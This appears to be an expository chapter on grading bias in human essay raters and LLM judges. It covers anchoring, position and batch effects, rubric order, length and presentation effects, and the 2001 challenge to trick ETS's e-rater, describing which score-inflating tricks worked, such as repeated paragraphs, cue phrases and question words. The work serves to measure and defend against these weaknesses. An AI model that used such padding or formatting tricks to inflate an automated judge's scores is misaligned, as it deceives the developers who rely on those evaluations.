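Earlier scores can stay in the input without anyone deciding to include them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gives the example of a revised answer that arrives with its previous score attached. Essay readers can also see the earlier score when they reread a script. Paden (1986), in *The Potential Dual Effect of Context Effects and Score Level Effects*, proposed a formula for score changes on rereading that included the surrounding essays and the score already on the script.

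With a language model, researchers can change the earlier work and the earlier verdict separately. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with requests for refunds and similar claims in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 65 borderline requests, each shown with three past cases that were near-copies of it. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points, an assimilation effect. When the past cases appeared without decisions, the model showed a contrast effect. Its approval rate was 26.2 points lower after cases whose facts supported approval than after cases whose facts supported denial. For example, a customer who has played a game for three hours looks worse beside three who stayed within the two-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Luna also showed both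 effects.

This combination could reconcile the essay studies, although it doesn't show that human raters work the same way. Yao and colleagues chose requests on which the model's decisions already varied, so the effects would probably be smaller on clear cases. The past cases were also near-copies of the request being judged. When they were variants of a different request instead, changing their decisions moved approval by only 9 points, while the contrast effect remained at 22. Successive essays are rarely near-copies, so if grading works like refund decisions, contrast should be the stronger effect when grading essays.

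### Scoring a pair in both orders

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and says which is better. Judges in 2023 tended to favour either the first or the second answer, depending on the model, so the usual precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) traces this precaution to work by Zheng and colleagues that year.

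Suppose a judge scores two answers out of 10 and adds 1.5 points to whichever comes first. Answer A deserves a 5 and answer B a 6.

| Order | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 6.5 | 6.0 | A |
| B first | 5.0 | 7.5 | B |
| Average | 5.75 | 6.75 | B |

The averages give the right winner and the right gap of one point, but both are 0.75 too high, which matters if there is a pass mark.

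Many judges output only a winner. Here A would win in one order and B in the other, so the developer would record a tie. B has to be more than 1.5 points better to win in both orders. Swapping the order therefore stops the weaker answer from winning because of its position, but it can also hide a real difference in quality.

It also leaves in place any preference that doesn't depend on position. If the same judge gives A three extra points for its layout, A wrongly wins in both orders, by 9.5 to 6 when it comes first and by 8 to 7.5 when it comes second.

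Ties can hide bias as well as differences in quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and that presentation order also strongly influenced some judges. If a judge's verdict reverses when the answers are swapped, averaging the two verdicts produces a tie, even if the judge slightly prefers its own family. A developer who looks only at the averaged results may therefore underestimate the favouritism.

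### Grading in batches

Developers often put many answers in one prompt so that the model processes the instructions only once. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a different random order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

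That looks like contrast, but part of the gap would appear even if earlier verdicts had no influence. Each batch contains every proposal once, so after a good one, the other 29 are slightly weaker on average. This could account for up to 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points, since 1/29 is about 3.4%. Li and Ding's statistical model avoids this problem by estimating each proposal's quality separately, and it still shows that an acceptance made another acceptance less likely on the next proposal for all three judges. For Claude, each of the previous three verdicts had this effect.

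Strictness also varied from batch to batch. In the fitted model for GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance in an average batch has about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

Position within the batch can matter too. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared relevance scores for text passages judged in a batch with scores for the same passages judged one at a time. GPT-4o gave similar scores both ways. Sonnet and Nova Pro typically gave far lower scores in the batch, except to passages at the very front. Splitting the list into smaller batches made scores peak at the start of each batch.

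Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how often a verdict depends on the rest of the batch. One student wrote, correctly, that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct on its own, partly correct in two random batches and correct in a third. Across five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving 2,000 items to different random batches of 25 changed 11% to 22% of decisions on short answers and harmful comments. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions between batches. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, the five smaller models changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of their decisions.

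Small changes in a judge's underlying score can produce this many reversals because some items lie close to the borderline. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if half the items pass and the context accounts for a share $D$ of the variance in the scores, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is

$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

A context that accounts for just 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of the decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%.

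The researchers also stopped the models partway through a batch and edited the models' context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the texts of the other answers changed 9% to 26%. As with the refund requests, both the earlier work and the earlier verdicts affected decisions, although these figures don't show whether the effect was contrast or assimilation.

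The five models separated good items from bad about as well in batches as one at a time, so an accuracy check would barely have revealed any of this. Some items scored higher and others lower, which left overall accuracy nearly the same even though individual students got different results.

### What averaging over batches leaves

Xie and Alanwar tried grading each batch in nine different orders and taking a majority vote, but 52% to 60% of the reversals between two sets of batches remained. This is partly because shuffling a batch doesn't change which answers are in it, and partly because a majority vote ignores how close each verdict was. Their statistical model predicts that 42% to 45% of the reversals would remain after nine votes even if it made no difference which answers shared the batch.

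Voting over entirely different batches also varies the neighbours, but it doesn't reproduce the verdicts the judge gives when it sees each item alone. The majority of fifteen random batches disagreed with those verdicts on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. On harmful comments, Gemma-4 flagged 49% when it saw them one at a time and 31% when it saw them in batches. Adding more batches would make the batch verdict more stable but no closer to the single-item verdict. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and storing the processed instructions for reuse, which recovers most of the extra cost.

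Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging work well for finding the best item in a pool, provided it is sufficiently better than the rest. A more careful set of orders, the Williams square, can do better for the same money. With four answers it is:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

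Each answer appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

Comparing two groups is harder, because the same change in leniency can affect their acceptance rates differently. Suppose method 1 produces two proposals of quality 0 on the log-odds scale, and method 2 produces one of quality −2 and one of +2. The averages are equal, and without any influence from the batch the judge accepts half of each method's proposals. Now suppose the batch makes the judge more lenient and adds 1 to everything. Method 1's acceptance rate rises to 73%, but method 2's rises only to 61%, because its better proposal already had an 88% chance of being accepted. Collecting more batches would give a more precise estimate of this 12-point gap but wouldn't remove it. Li and Ding instead estimate quality with a statistical model that includes the effects of the batch. Someone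 who only wants to know how many proposals the judge will accept can still use the plain acceptance rates.

### The order of the rubric

The order of the score descriptions in a rubric can affect a judge even when it sees only one answer. Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges on a rubric with five score descriptions, shuffled so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by order would choose each position about 20% of the time. On a collection of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. In the usual rubric, which runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last description would look like leniency.

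The order of the criteria also matters. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's best and worst place averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B. Kim, in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, notes that little is known about whether the order of criteria affects halo in human raters. Giving an AI judge each criterion in a separate request halved halo in Sunkavalli's test, and it also leaves no list of criteria to put in order.

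These shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, first using scores given with the score descriptions in a fixed order, then using scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes probably happened because averaging broke ties. With a fixed order, a judge with its temperature set to zero tends to repeat the same whole-number score, while an average over ten orders can fall between whole numbers.

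Averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with human scores mainly for judges that strongly favored certain positions. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

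## Handwriting, length and polish

In 1927, James asked teachers to grade four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, when the teachers had had time to forget their first grades, they graded the compositions again with the legibility of two reversed. Legibility made a difference of nine points. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes this experiment and pools the results of 17 papers on how an essay's presentation affects its score.

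### The same essay in another hand

Neat pupils may also write better, so comparing them with messy pupils would not show whether graders reward neatness. Most of the experiments therefore start from a single essay. The researcher makes two copies with identical wording, one easy to read and one hard to read, and has each grader score one. Apart from chance, any difference in the average score must come from the presentation. To study spelling or grammar, the researcher adds or corrects errors without changing the ideas.

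| Change to the essay | Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 |
| Less legible handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

Graham and colleagues estimate that poor but readable handwriting would move a school pupil's typical paper from the 50th percentile to between the 10th and the 22nd. That probably overstates the effect. Most of the handwriting experiments used two compositions and dozens of graders, so the standard deviation mainly reflects how much graders disagree about the same composition. In a real pile, the essays differ too, and if they differ as much as the graders do, the total spread is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The effect then shrinks from 1.03 to about 0.73 standard deviations,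 which is still large.

The spelling results vary more than the average suggests. In one experiment, misspelling 3% of the words lowered the score by 0.59 standard deviations, but in another, misspelling 13% had no effect. The second experiment used a college student's essay, which graders may treat differently. Nobody has established how many errors it takes to affect a score.

In four of the five spelling experiments, the graders were supposed to judge content. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trainee teachers in one of them, a 1966 study, were explicitly told to grade on content alone. Scoring spelling is reasonable in a test of English, but these graders had been told to ignore it and failed to do so.

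### Typed essays score lower

Four researchers at ETS found that essays scored higher on average when handwritten than when typed, however the students had originally written them (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992, *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process*). According to Education Week (1994), they selected 32 students who had each written one essay by hand and another on a computer for a pilot test of prospective teachers. Professional typists, told not to correct anything, typed up the handwritten essays, and transcribers copied the typed ones out by hand.

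The researchers then repeated the experiment with new readers, changing the training to tell them about the effect and ask them to apply the same criteria to both formats. The gap shrank by about 25%. The researchers judged the remaining gap small and unlikely to affect many certification decisions, but still recommended monitoring it during live scoring.

They had also double-spaced the typed essays, in case readers were marking them down for looking short, so the training may not have caused the improvement. Russell and Tao tested the spacing separately with 172 school essays in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (2004). Among eighth-graders, the handwritten essays averaged 16.1 out of 20, the single-spaced typed essays 13.9 and the double-spaced typed essays 14.0. Double spacing did not consistently raise scores in the other grades either.

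Russell and Tao also asked two readers to mark every error they noticed in 30 essays. The readers marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors in a typed essay and 4.7 in a handwritten one, although the errors were the same. In interviews, some raters said that they expected typed work to be finished, or that handwriting made them feel closer to the student.

If print lets raters see spelling errors that handwriting hides, the typed score for spelling may be the more accurate one, so a lower score for typed essays isn't necessarily a bias against typing. An experiment with identical texts can show that appearance affects scores, but it can't show which score is right.

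A second study, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004), helps separate these explanations. Eight raters scored 60 more eighth-grade essays in four versions, and each rater saw each essay only once. Four other raters scored two of the versions after extra training.

| Version | Topic development (out of 12) | English conventions (out of 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
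| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |
| Typed in a font like handwriting | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |
| Handwritten, extra training | 8.78 | 6.28 | 15.07 |
| Typed, extra training | 8.73 | 6.48 | 15.22 |

Correcting the spelling closed the whole gap in English conventions but only about two-fifths of the gap in topic development, where spelling isn't supposed to count. Something else, such as higher expectations of typed work, was also lowering the scores for ideas. The font that imitated handwriting removed the gap completely, even though every misspelling remained.

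The extra training worked too. All the raters had received three hours of standard instruction in the rubric, which hadn't prevented the effect. The four in the second group also compared handwritten and typed copies of the same essays, scored some in both formats and discussed why their scores differed. Afterwards, they scored the two formats almost equally. Graham and colleagues call the ETS training result similar, but most of the gap remained after that training. Perhaps practice with paired copies works better than a warning, though it is hard to be sure with only four raters.

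Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, again found a slight advantage for handwritten essays but no difference between scoring on a screen and on paper.

### The SAT essay and the clock

In March 2005 the SAT, an American college admissions test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at a few dozen published sample essays. The shortest, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he could guess an essay's score from its length, even from across a room. The Columbia Journalism Review repeated his claim that grading by length alone would be right over 90% of the time.

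The College Board, which owns the SAT, studied 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, reports a correlation of .62 between word count and score. Length therefore accounted for 39% of the variation in scores, which is substantial but far less than Perelman had seen. On the test's scale of 2 to 12, guessing the average score for every essay would give a typical error of 1.7 points, and knowing the word count reduces that only to about 1.4. Perelman's samples included essays used to train graders. A testing organisation probably picks clear examples of each score for training, which would make the link between length and score look stronger than it is among ordinary essays.

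Some students believed that reaching the second page would impress the graders. Students who reached it averaged 7.4, and those who didn't averaged 5.3. After adjusting for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. The remaining gap might mean that graders respond to how long an essay looks. It could also come from the adjustment, which assumes that each extra word adds the same amount to the score whether the essay has 100 words or 400.

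Kobrin and colleagues argue that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, as the rubric asks. Others argue more broadly that length is partly a legitimate sign of ability, because a better writer can think of more to say in 25 minutes and get more of it down.

Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compares tests with different time limits. Length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In a set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%. Perelman concludes that the importance of length comes almost entirely from short timed tests, which require a kind of writing with no real counterpart outside testing.

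But we would expect the same decline if the fluency argument is right. If length shows how quickly someone can compose an argument, it should matter less when everyone has time to finish. A word limit also weakens the correlation by itself, because length can't explain much of the difference in scores when essays are nearly the same length. Perelman's comparison does show that a scorer can't assume a rule about length that works for one task will work for another. Whether composing quickly should count depends on what the test is for. Speed seems more relevant to answering a customer by the end of the day than to writing a dissertation.

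Fleckenstein and colleagues cite research in which a formula using only the word count and its square accounted for 53% of the variation in human ratings. They also cite evidence that ETS's automated scorer, e-rater, gave length even more weight than human raters did. A program that learns from human scores may therefore exaggerate the raters' preference for length.

### Separating length from quality

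Powers (2005), in *Wordiness*, suggested ways to study whether length threatens the validity of a score. Researchers can measure the writers' ability by other means and check whether length still predicts the score, or they can run an experiment that varies length while holding quality constant. Fleckenstein and colleagues tried both methods.

The researchers first used 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to write. Professional raters at ETS scored the essays from 0 to 5. As a separate measure of proficiency, the researchers combined the students' English grades, reading and listening scores, and ratings of their own writing ability. Proficiency and background characteristics such as gender accounted for 38% of the variation in essay scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Among otherwise similar students, essays that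 were 82 words longer scored about 0.3 points higher on average.

Those 24 percentage points are not all bias. Someone can read English well and still struggle to build an argument in it, and none of the researchers' measures tested that skill directly. If students who argue well also write more, some of the effect attributed to length will be due to the quality of their arguments.

For the experiment, the researchers chose 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same scores from the professional raters. They then asked 84 trainee teachers to score nine essays each. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. Length lowered scores most among the weakest essays, where the short ones averaged 2.33 and the long ones 1.49.

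The trainees appear to be biased against long essays, but the professionals' scores may already have included a bonus for length. If the professionals add half a point to a long essay and take half a point off a short one, a long essay that deserves 2.5 and a short one that deserves 3.5 will both get a 3, and the experiment will treat them as equal. A trainee who ignored length would correctly score the short one higher. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained experts. However, they also cite two studies in which the correlation between length and score was slightly stronger for experienced raters than for novices, so expertise may not protect against this bias.

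Kobrin and colleagues proposed a cleaner experiment, in which researchers write essays that use the same topic and examples and differ only in length. In the library answer, the pupil's mother "has not been inside it since March". A padded version might say that she "has not once been inside the library building at any time since the month of March". If the padded version scores higher for support, the rater is rewarding length, because the extra words add no information.

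Even this design doesn't hold everything constant, because padding makes the prose worse. A rater is right to give the padded version a lower score for language. The experiment works best with a criterion that padding shouldn't affect, such as support or factual accuracy.

### Testing an AI judge for the same biases

An AI judge that reads typed text doesn't see handwriting, but it does receive the characters that mark headings, bold type and bullet points. It may have learned to favor these, or length, from human preferences in its training data. James's method can test for this, and is easier to use with an AI judge. James had to wait two months for his teachers to forget, and Russell and Tao had to give each version to different raters. The same AI judge can score all the versions in separate calls within a minute. Scoring an unchanged copy repeatedly would show how much of any difference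 is random.

The hard part is changing the presentation without changing the substance. For example, an answer might tell the parent of a feverish six-week-old to have the baby seen now and to give no medicine first.

- *Formatting* is the easiest to isolate. The developer can turn the two instructions into bullet points and leave every word as it was.
- *Length* requires new words, so the developer has to check that they add no information. Repeating the instruction is safe, but explaining the reason for it isn't, because an explanation may deserve credit.
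- *Fluency* can follow the human experiments. The developer adds grammatical errors that leave the medical meaning intact and looks at the score for accuracy.
- *Confidence* is the hardest. "This is probably a virus" and "this is a virus" make different claims, and the evidence may support only the first. A judge that scores them differently may be assessing accuracy. It is safer to change only phrases with no medical content, such as an opening "I'm glad you asked me this".

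The test answers should range from bad to good, because the trainee teachers' reaction to length depended on the quality of the essay. Bullet points might sway a judge when an answer is mediocre but not when it is excellent, and a test that used only excellent answers would miss the problem.

If bullet points raise a judge's scores by 0.3 on a ten-point scale, that hardly affects a comparison between models that are two points apart, but it can reverse the order of models that are 0.2 apart.

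### Length-controlled evaluation

Instead of changing the judge, a developer can correct for length afterwards. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, popularised a method of this kind. In a simplified version, the developer fits the equation

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,d$$

where $P$ is the chance that the judge prefers the new model's answer and $d$ is how much longer that answer is than the baseline's. The number $b$ describes how strongly the judge's choice varies with length. To estimate it, the developer needs questions on which the difference in length varies. The length-controlled win rate is the model's predicted win rate when $d$ is zero.

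Suppose that $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.8 and the new model's answers are typically one unit longer. With the length difference included, the right side is 1.0 and the chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}} \approx 0.73$$

With $d$ set to zero, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

Most of the model's lead over the baseline has disappeared. If its extra words were padding, that is a fair correction.

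The extra words may not have been padding. Suppose one model adds forty words listing the warning signs that should send a parent to hospital, while another adds forty words of repeated reassurance. In the equation, both additions count only as forty words. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, $b$ includes the value of that information, and setting $d$ to zero removes it along with the bias. The 24 percentage points in the essay study have the same problem.

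Controlling for length can also leave other biases in place. If two models write answers of equal length and one uses more bold headings, the correction won't remove any preference the judge has for headings. The developer could add a term for headings, but headings may also help a reader find the urgent advice, so the same question arises.

A word limit in the task avoids some of this. Perelman points out that most academic and professional writing tasks come with an expected length, and that longer papers within the range are generally no better than shorter ones. A benchmark that asks for an answer of 150 to 200 words leaves the judge little difference in length to reward. It also tests whether a model can choose what to leave out, but it can't show whether the model would have chosen a sensible length by itself.

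### When presentation should count

Fleckenstein and colleagues contrast an argumentative essay, which needs room to develop its case, with an e-mail, which readers expect to be concise. They also suggest that length may be a fair sign of competence in a foreign language, since learners who struggle to find words will write less. Length can therefore be part of the construct for some tasks but not others.

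In the medical example, concision affects how useful the answer is. A parent with a feverish baby needs to find the instruction to get help quickly, and a page of good advice about thermometers can make it hard to find. As with bold headings, putting that instruction first should count towards usefulness but not towards medical accuracy.

A criterion such as "is concise" doesn't specify how short an answer should be, so a judge could prefer one that omits the warning signs. The criterion "tells the parent to get medical help in the first sentence" rewards the part of concision that matters here without penalising an answer that goes on to list the warning signs. A developer can also check it without counting words.

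## The 2001 challenge to trick e-rater

Length and layout can sway a score even when the writer isn't trying to manipulate it. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) studied deliberate attempts to trick a scoring program. ETS invited people to write essays that its own program, e-rater, would score too high or too low.

ETS had used e-rater since 1999 and was considering it for the GRE. Critics said a computer could not tell an inspired essay from one that was merely correct. The researchers thought that sceptics needed to test the program thoroughly, and that a good way to arrange this was to tell them how it worked.

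### How the early e-rater produced a score

E-rater used Page's basic method, but its features covered sentence structure, organisation and content. For organisation, it looked for cue words and phrases, such as "for example" or "in conclusion", that often mark a step in an argument. For content, it checked whether the essay used the vocabulary of good answers to the same question.

The second version of e-rater was simpler. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) lists a small set of features and a single scoring model for all questions among that version's innovations.

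An invented scorer with only two features shows the weakness of this approach. Suppose it gives

$$\text{score} = 1.5 + 0.3\,c + 0.1\,s$$

where $c$ is the number of cue phrases and $s$ the number of complex sentences. An essay with three cue phrases and six complex sentences gets 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3. If the writer pastes in the whole essay two more times, the counts triple and the score becomes 1.5 + 2.7 + 1.8 = 6, although the essay contains no new ideas. A scorer that counted cue phrases per hundred words would not fall for this, because repeating an essay doesn't change its rates.

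### What the writers and readers knew

The study used four GRE questions. Two asked for the writer's view on an issue of general interest. The other two presented an argument and asked the writer to evaluate its logic, so agreeing or disagreeing with it was not enough.

Each writer received two of the questions and was asked to write two essays on each, one that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate, and to explain why the trick should work. ETS described e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for, so the writers knew much more about it than an ordinary candidate would have.

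Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS specialists in writing assessment. They submitted 63 essays out of a possible 108, because not everyone wrote all four.

Two trained readers scored every essay from 1 to 6 using the normal GRE criteria, with 0 for an essay that ignored the question. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was trying to do. The researchers subtracted the average of the two readers' scores from e-rater's score to get the size of e-rater's error.

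### The results

The researchers had also compared e-rater with human readers on essays whose writers had not been asked to trick it. For *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000), about 1,700 prospective graduate students each wrote two GRE essays.

| Scores within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to trick e-rater |
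|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

The trick essays were a little harder for people to agree on, but the two readers' scores still correlated at .82, about the same as for ordinary essays. E-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37.

The 65% applies to 63 essays that people wrote to make e-rater fail. It doesn't estimate how the program would do in a real examination, where few candidates would have a description of it and be free to write nonsense.

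The writers were much better at getting scores that were too high than too low. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of research summaries, gives figures for how far e-rater's score was from the readers' average in the direction the writer had predicted. The writers made no prediction for the other nine essays.

| Size of the error | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
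|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| 2 or 2.5 points | 5 | 3 |
| 1 or 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| No error, or the opposite error | 4 | 14 |

The researchers counted 26 successes out of 30 for the high essays and 10 out of 24 for the low ones. This count is generous to the writers because it includes half-point differences between e-rater's score and the readers' average. If one reader gives an essay a 3 and the other gives it a 4, the average is 3.5, so a 4 from e-rater counts as a successful trick even though a trained reader gave the same score. If we count only differences of a full point or more, the writers succeeded with 20 of the 30 high essays and 6 of the 24 low ones.

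### Why it was easier to raise a score

A writer can get too high a score by supplying whatever the program measures and neglecting everything else. The two most effective tricks were to repeat the same set of paragraphs several times, and to repeat a single paragraph with the first sentence reworded, a few key words replaced and the remaining sentences reordered. The readers could see at once that the essay had stopped developing.

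NCTE, an American association of English teachers, notes in its bibliography on machine scoring that e-rater gave its top score to some essays that repeated paragraphs or used key phrases from the question. An essay can use the right words about an argument without identifying any of its flaws. Other essays that used faulty logic, or rambled and missed the point, got inflated scores as long as they included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

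A writer who wants the program to score an essay too low has to impress two trained readers while leaving out what the program rewards. This is hard because good writing usually contains it anyway. Someone who critiques an argument about library hours will mention libraries and hours, and will probably write "however". The invented scorer would give only 2 points to an essay with no cue phrases and five complex sentences, but few people can write a brilliant essay under those restrictions.

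It is also easier to write an essay that deserves a 1 than one that deserves a 6. Some of the writers who tried to make e-rater score their essays too low may have failed because the readers also gave those essays low scores.

Part of the difference may not have come from the tricks. If e-rater was lenient with this whole batch of essays, the high predictions would have seemed to succeed and the low ones would have failed. The early e-rater also gave fewer extreme scores than human readers did, so it would have overrated some terrible essays without any trick. But it should also have underrated some excellent ones, which would have helped the writers who were trying to be underrated.

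### What ETS did about it

Later versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters. ETS also added filters for essays that share very little vocabulary with the question. Its researchers tested a set of such flags on GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. The flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had given a 0.

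Those figures are weak evidence about deliberate tricks, since an essay can get a 0 just for ignoring the question. A flag for repetition also won't catch a nonsensical essay that doesn't repeat itself. The 2001 report concluded that e-rater might fail if it were the only method of scoring in a high-stakes test. The GRE uses e-rater only to check a human score, so a candidate who tricks it gains little beyond a second human reader.

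### Measuring one trick at a time

The challenge showed that e-rater could be fooled, but not how much each trick changed a score, because no writer also submitted an honest version of the same essay. In two later projects, ETS researchers altered essays themselves so that they could compare the scores before and after.

*Managing What We Can Measure* (Higgins and Heilman, 2014) proposed a way to assess the risk of gaming before a testing programme starts using a scorer. Higgins and Heilman demonstrated it on open-source short-answer scoring programs from the ASAP competition. A patent by the same two researchers and three colleagues, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), appears to describe the same experiment.

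The researchers tested three scorers on answers to ten questions. They changed the answers in three ways:

- repeating the whole answer once or twice more
- adding 15 or 30 words from the question
- adding between 5 and 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary

They measured susceptibility as the average rise in score,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(\text{changed answer}_i) - \text{Score}(\text{original answer}_i)\big]$$

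Three levels of repetition, three of question words and six of academic words, counting "none" as a level each time, give 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. For each question and scorer, the researchers reported the combination that raised scores the most.

One of the three scorers was much easier to trick than the others. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised its scores by more than a point on average. If these were the ASAP questions, where full marks were only two or three points, that is a large effect. Repeating the answer twice more raised this scorer's scores by only 0.18 points on average, and affected the other two less. All three were somewhat vulnerable to words from the question.

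Repetition was among the best tricks against e-rater, but a trick that works on one scorer may not work on another, so a testing programme has to find out which tricks work on its own scorer. Reporting the most effective combination gives a worst case only among the tricks that the researchers thought of. In 2001 the writers had to invent the tricks, which is a better way to discover new ones.

An average also doesn't show which answers gained. A rise of 0.18 could mean that every answer gained a little, or that 18% gained a whole point and the rest gained nothing.

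### Ten words in an essay of 200

In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) studied a subtler trick, replacing some of an essay's words with rarer synonyms. Later scoring programs measure vocabulary, as Page's did, so a candidate might hope that "commence" would score better than "start".

They replaced up to 5% of the words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. (BABEL is a program that generates nonsense essays.) A candidate who has memorised a list of impressive words could certainly use more. Even if most scores stay the same when 5% of the words are replaced, they may change at 20%.

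Using more synonyms might not help the candidate, however, because synonyms rarely fit every sentence and newer versions of e-rater check whether words belong together. The sensible test is to vary the number of synonyms and see where the score starts to change, and in which direction.

### When the machine's score should rise

A rise in the machine's score is not always a mistake. Sometimes the rarer word is the better word, and the essay deserves more credit. To find out, researchers need human scores for both versions. The undeserved gain is then

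$$(M_1 - M_0) - (H_1 - H_0)$$

where $M$ is the machine's score, $H$ is the human score, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the change. Here are three invented cases.

| Change to the essay | Machine's score | Human score | Final gap | Undeserved gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated paragraphs | 3, then 5 | 3, then 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rarer words that fit well | 3, then 4 | 3, then 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A new title | 5, then 5 | 3, then 3 | 2 | 0 |

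The rise in the machine's score, taken alone, would make the well-chosen words look like a successful trick. The 2001 study looked only at the final gap, and by that measure we would blame the new title for an error that was there from the start.

Human scores are expensive, but researchers can probably do without them when testing crude changes. No reader will give extra credit for thirty random words at the end of an answer. The patent's method assumes that such changes deserve no extra points, so it can test thousands of altered answers automatically. This assumption becomes riskier as the changes become more like real editing. For those changes, different people should read the original and altered answers, as in the handwriting experiments.

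### What agreement on sincere essays leaves out

Higgins and colleagues point out that developers typically judge a scoring program by how well it agrees with human raters. Developers nearly always measure this agreement on essays by people who were trying to write well. In such essays, as in the ones Page used, the features a program counts tend to accompany the qualities readers value, but a trick essay can include the linking phrases of a good argument without making one.

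A study in Wendler and Bridgeman compared versions of e-rater with and without the two features that check an essay's vocabulary against other answers to the same question. The numbers are correlations between each version's scores and one human rater's scores.

| | Issue essays | Argument essays |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | .74 | .79 |
| E-rater with content features | .80 | .79 |
| E-rater without content features | .79 | .76 |

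Removing every check on whether the essay used the right vocabulary for its question barely affected agreement, because nearly all candidates answer the question they were asked. But without those checks, a fluent essay on an entirely different subject could get a high score unless a separate filter stopped it, and the agreement figures barely reflect that risk.

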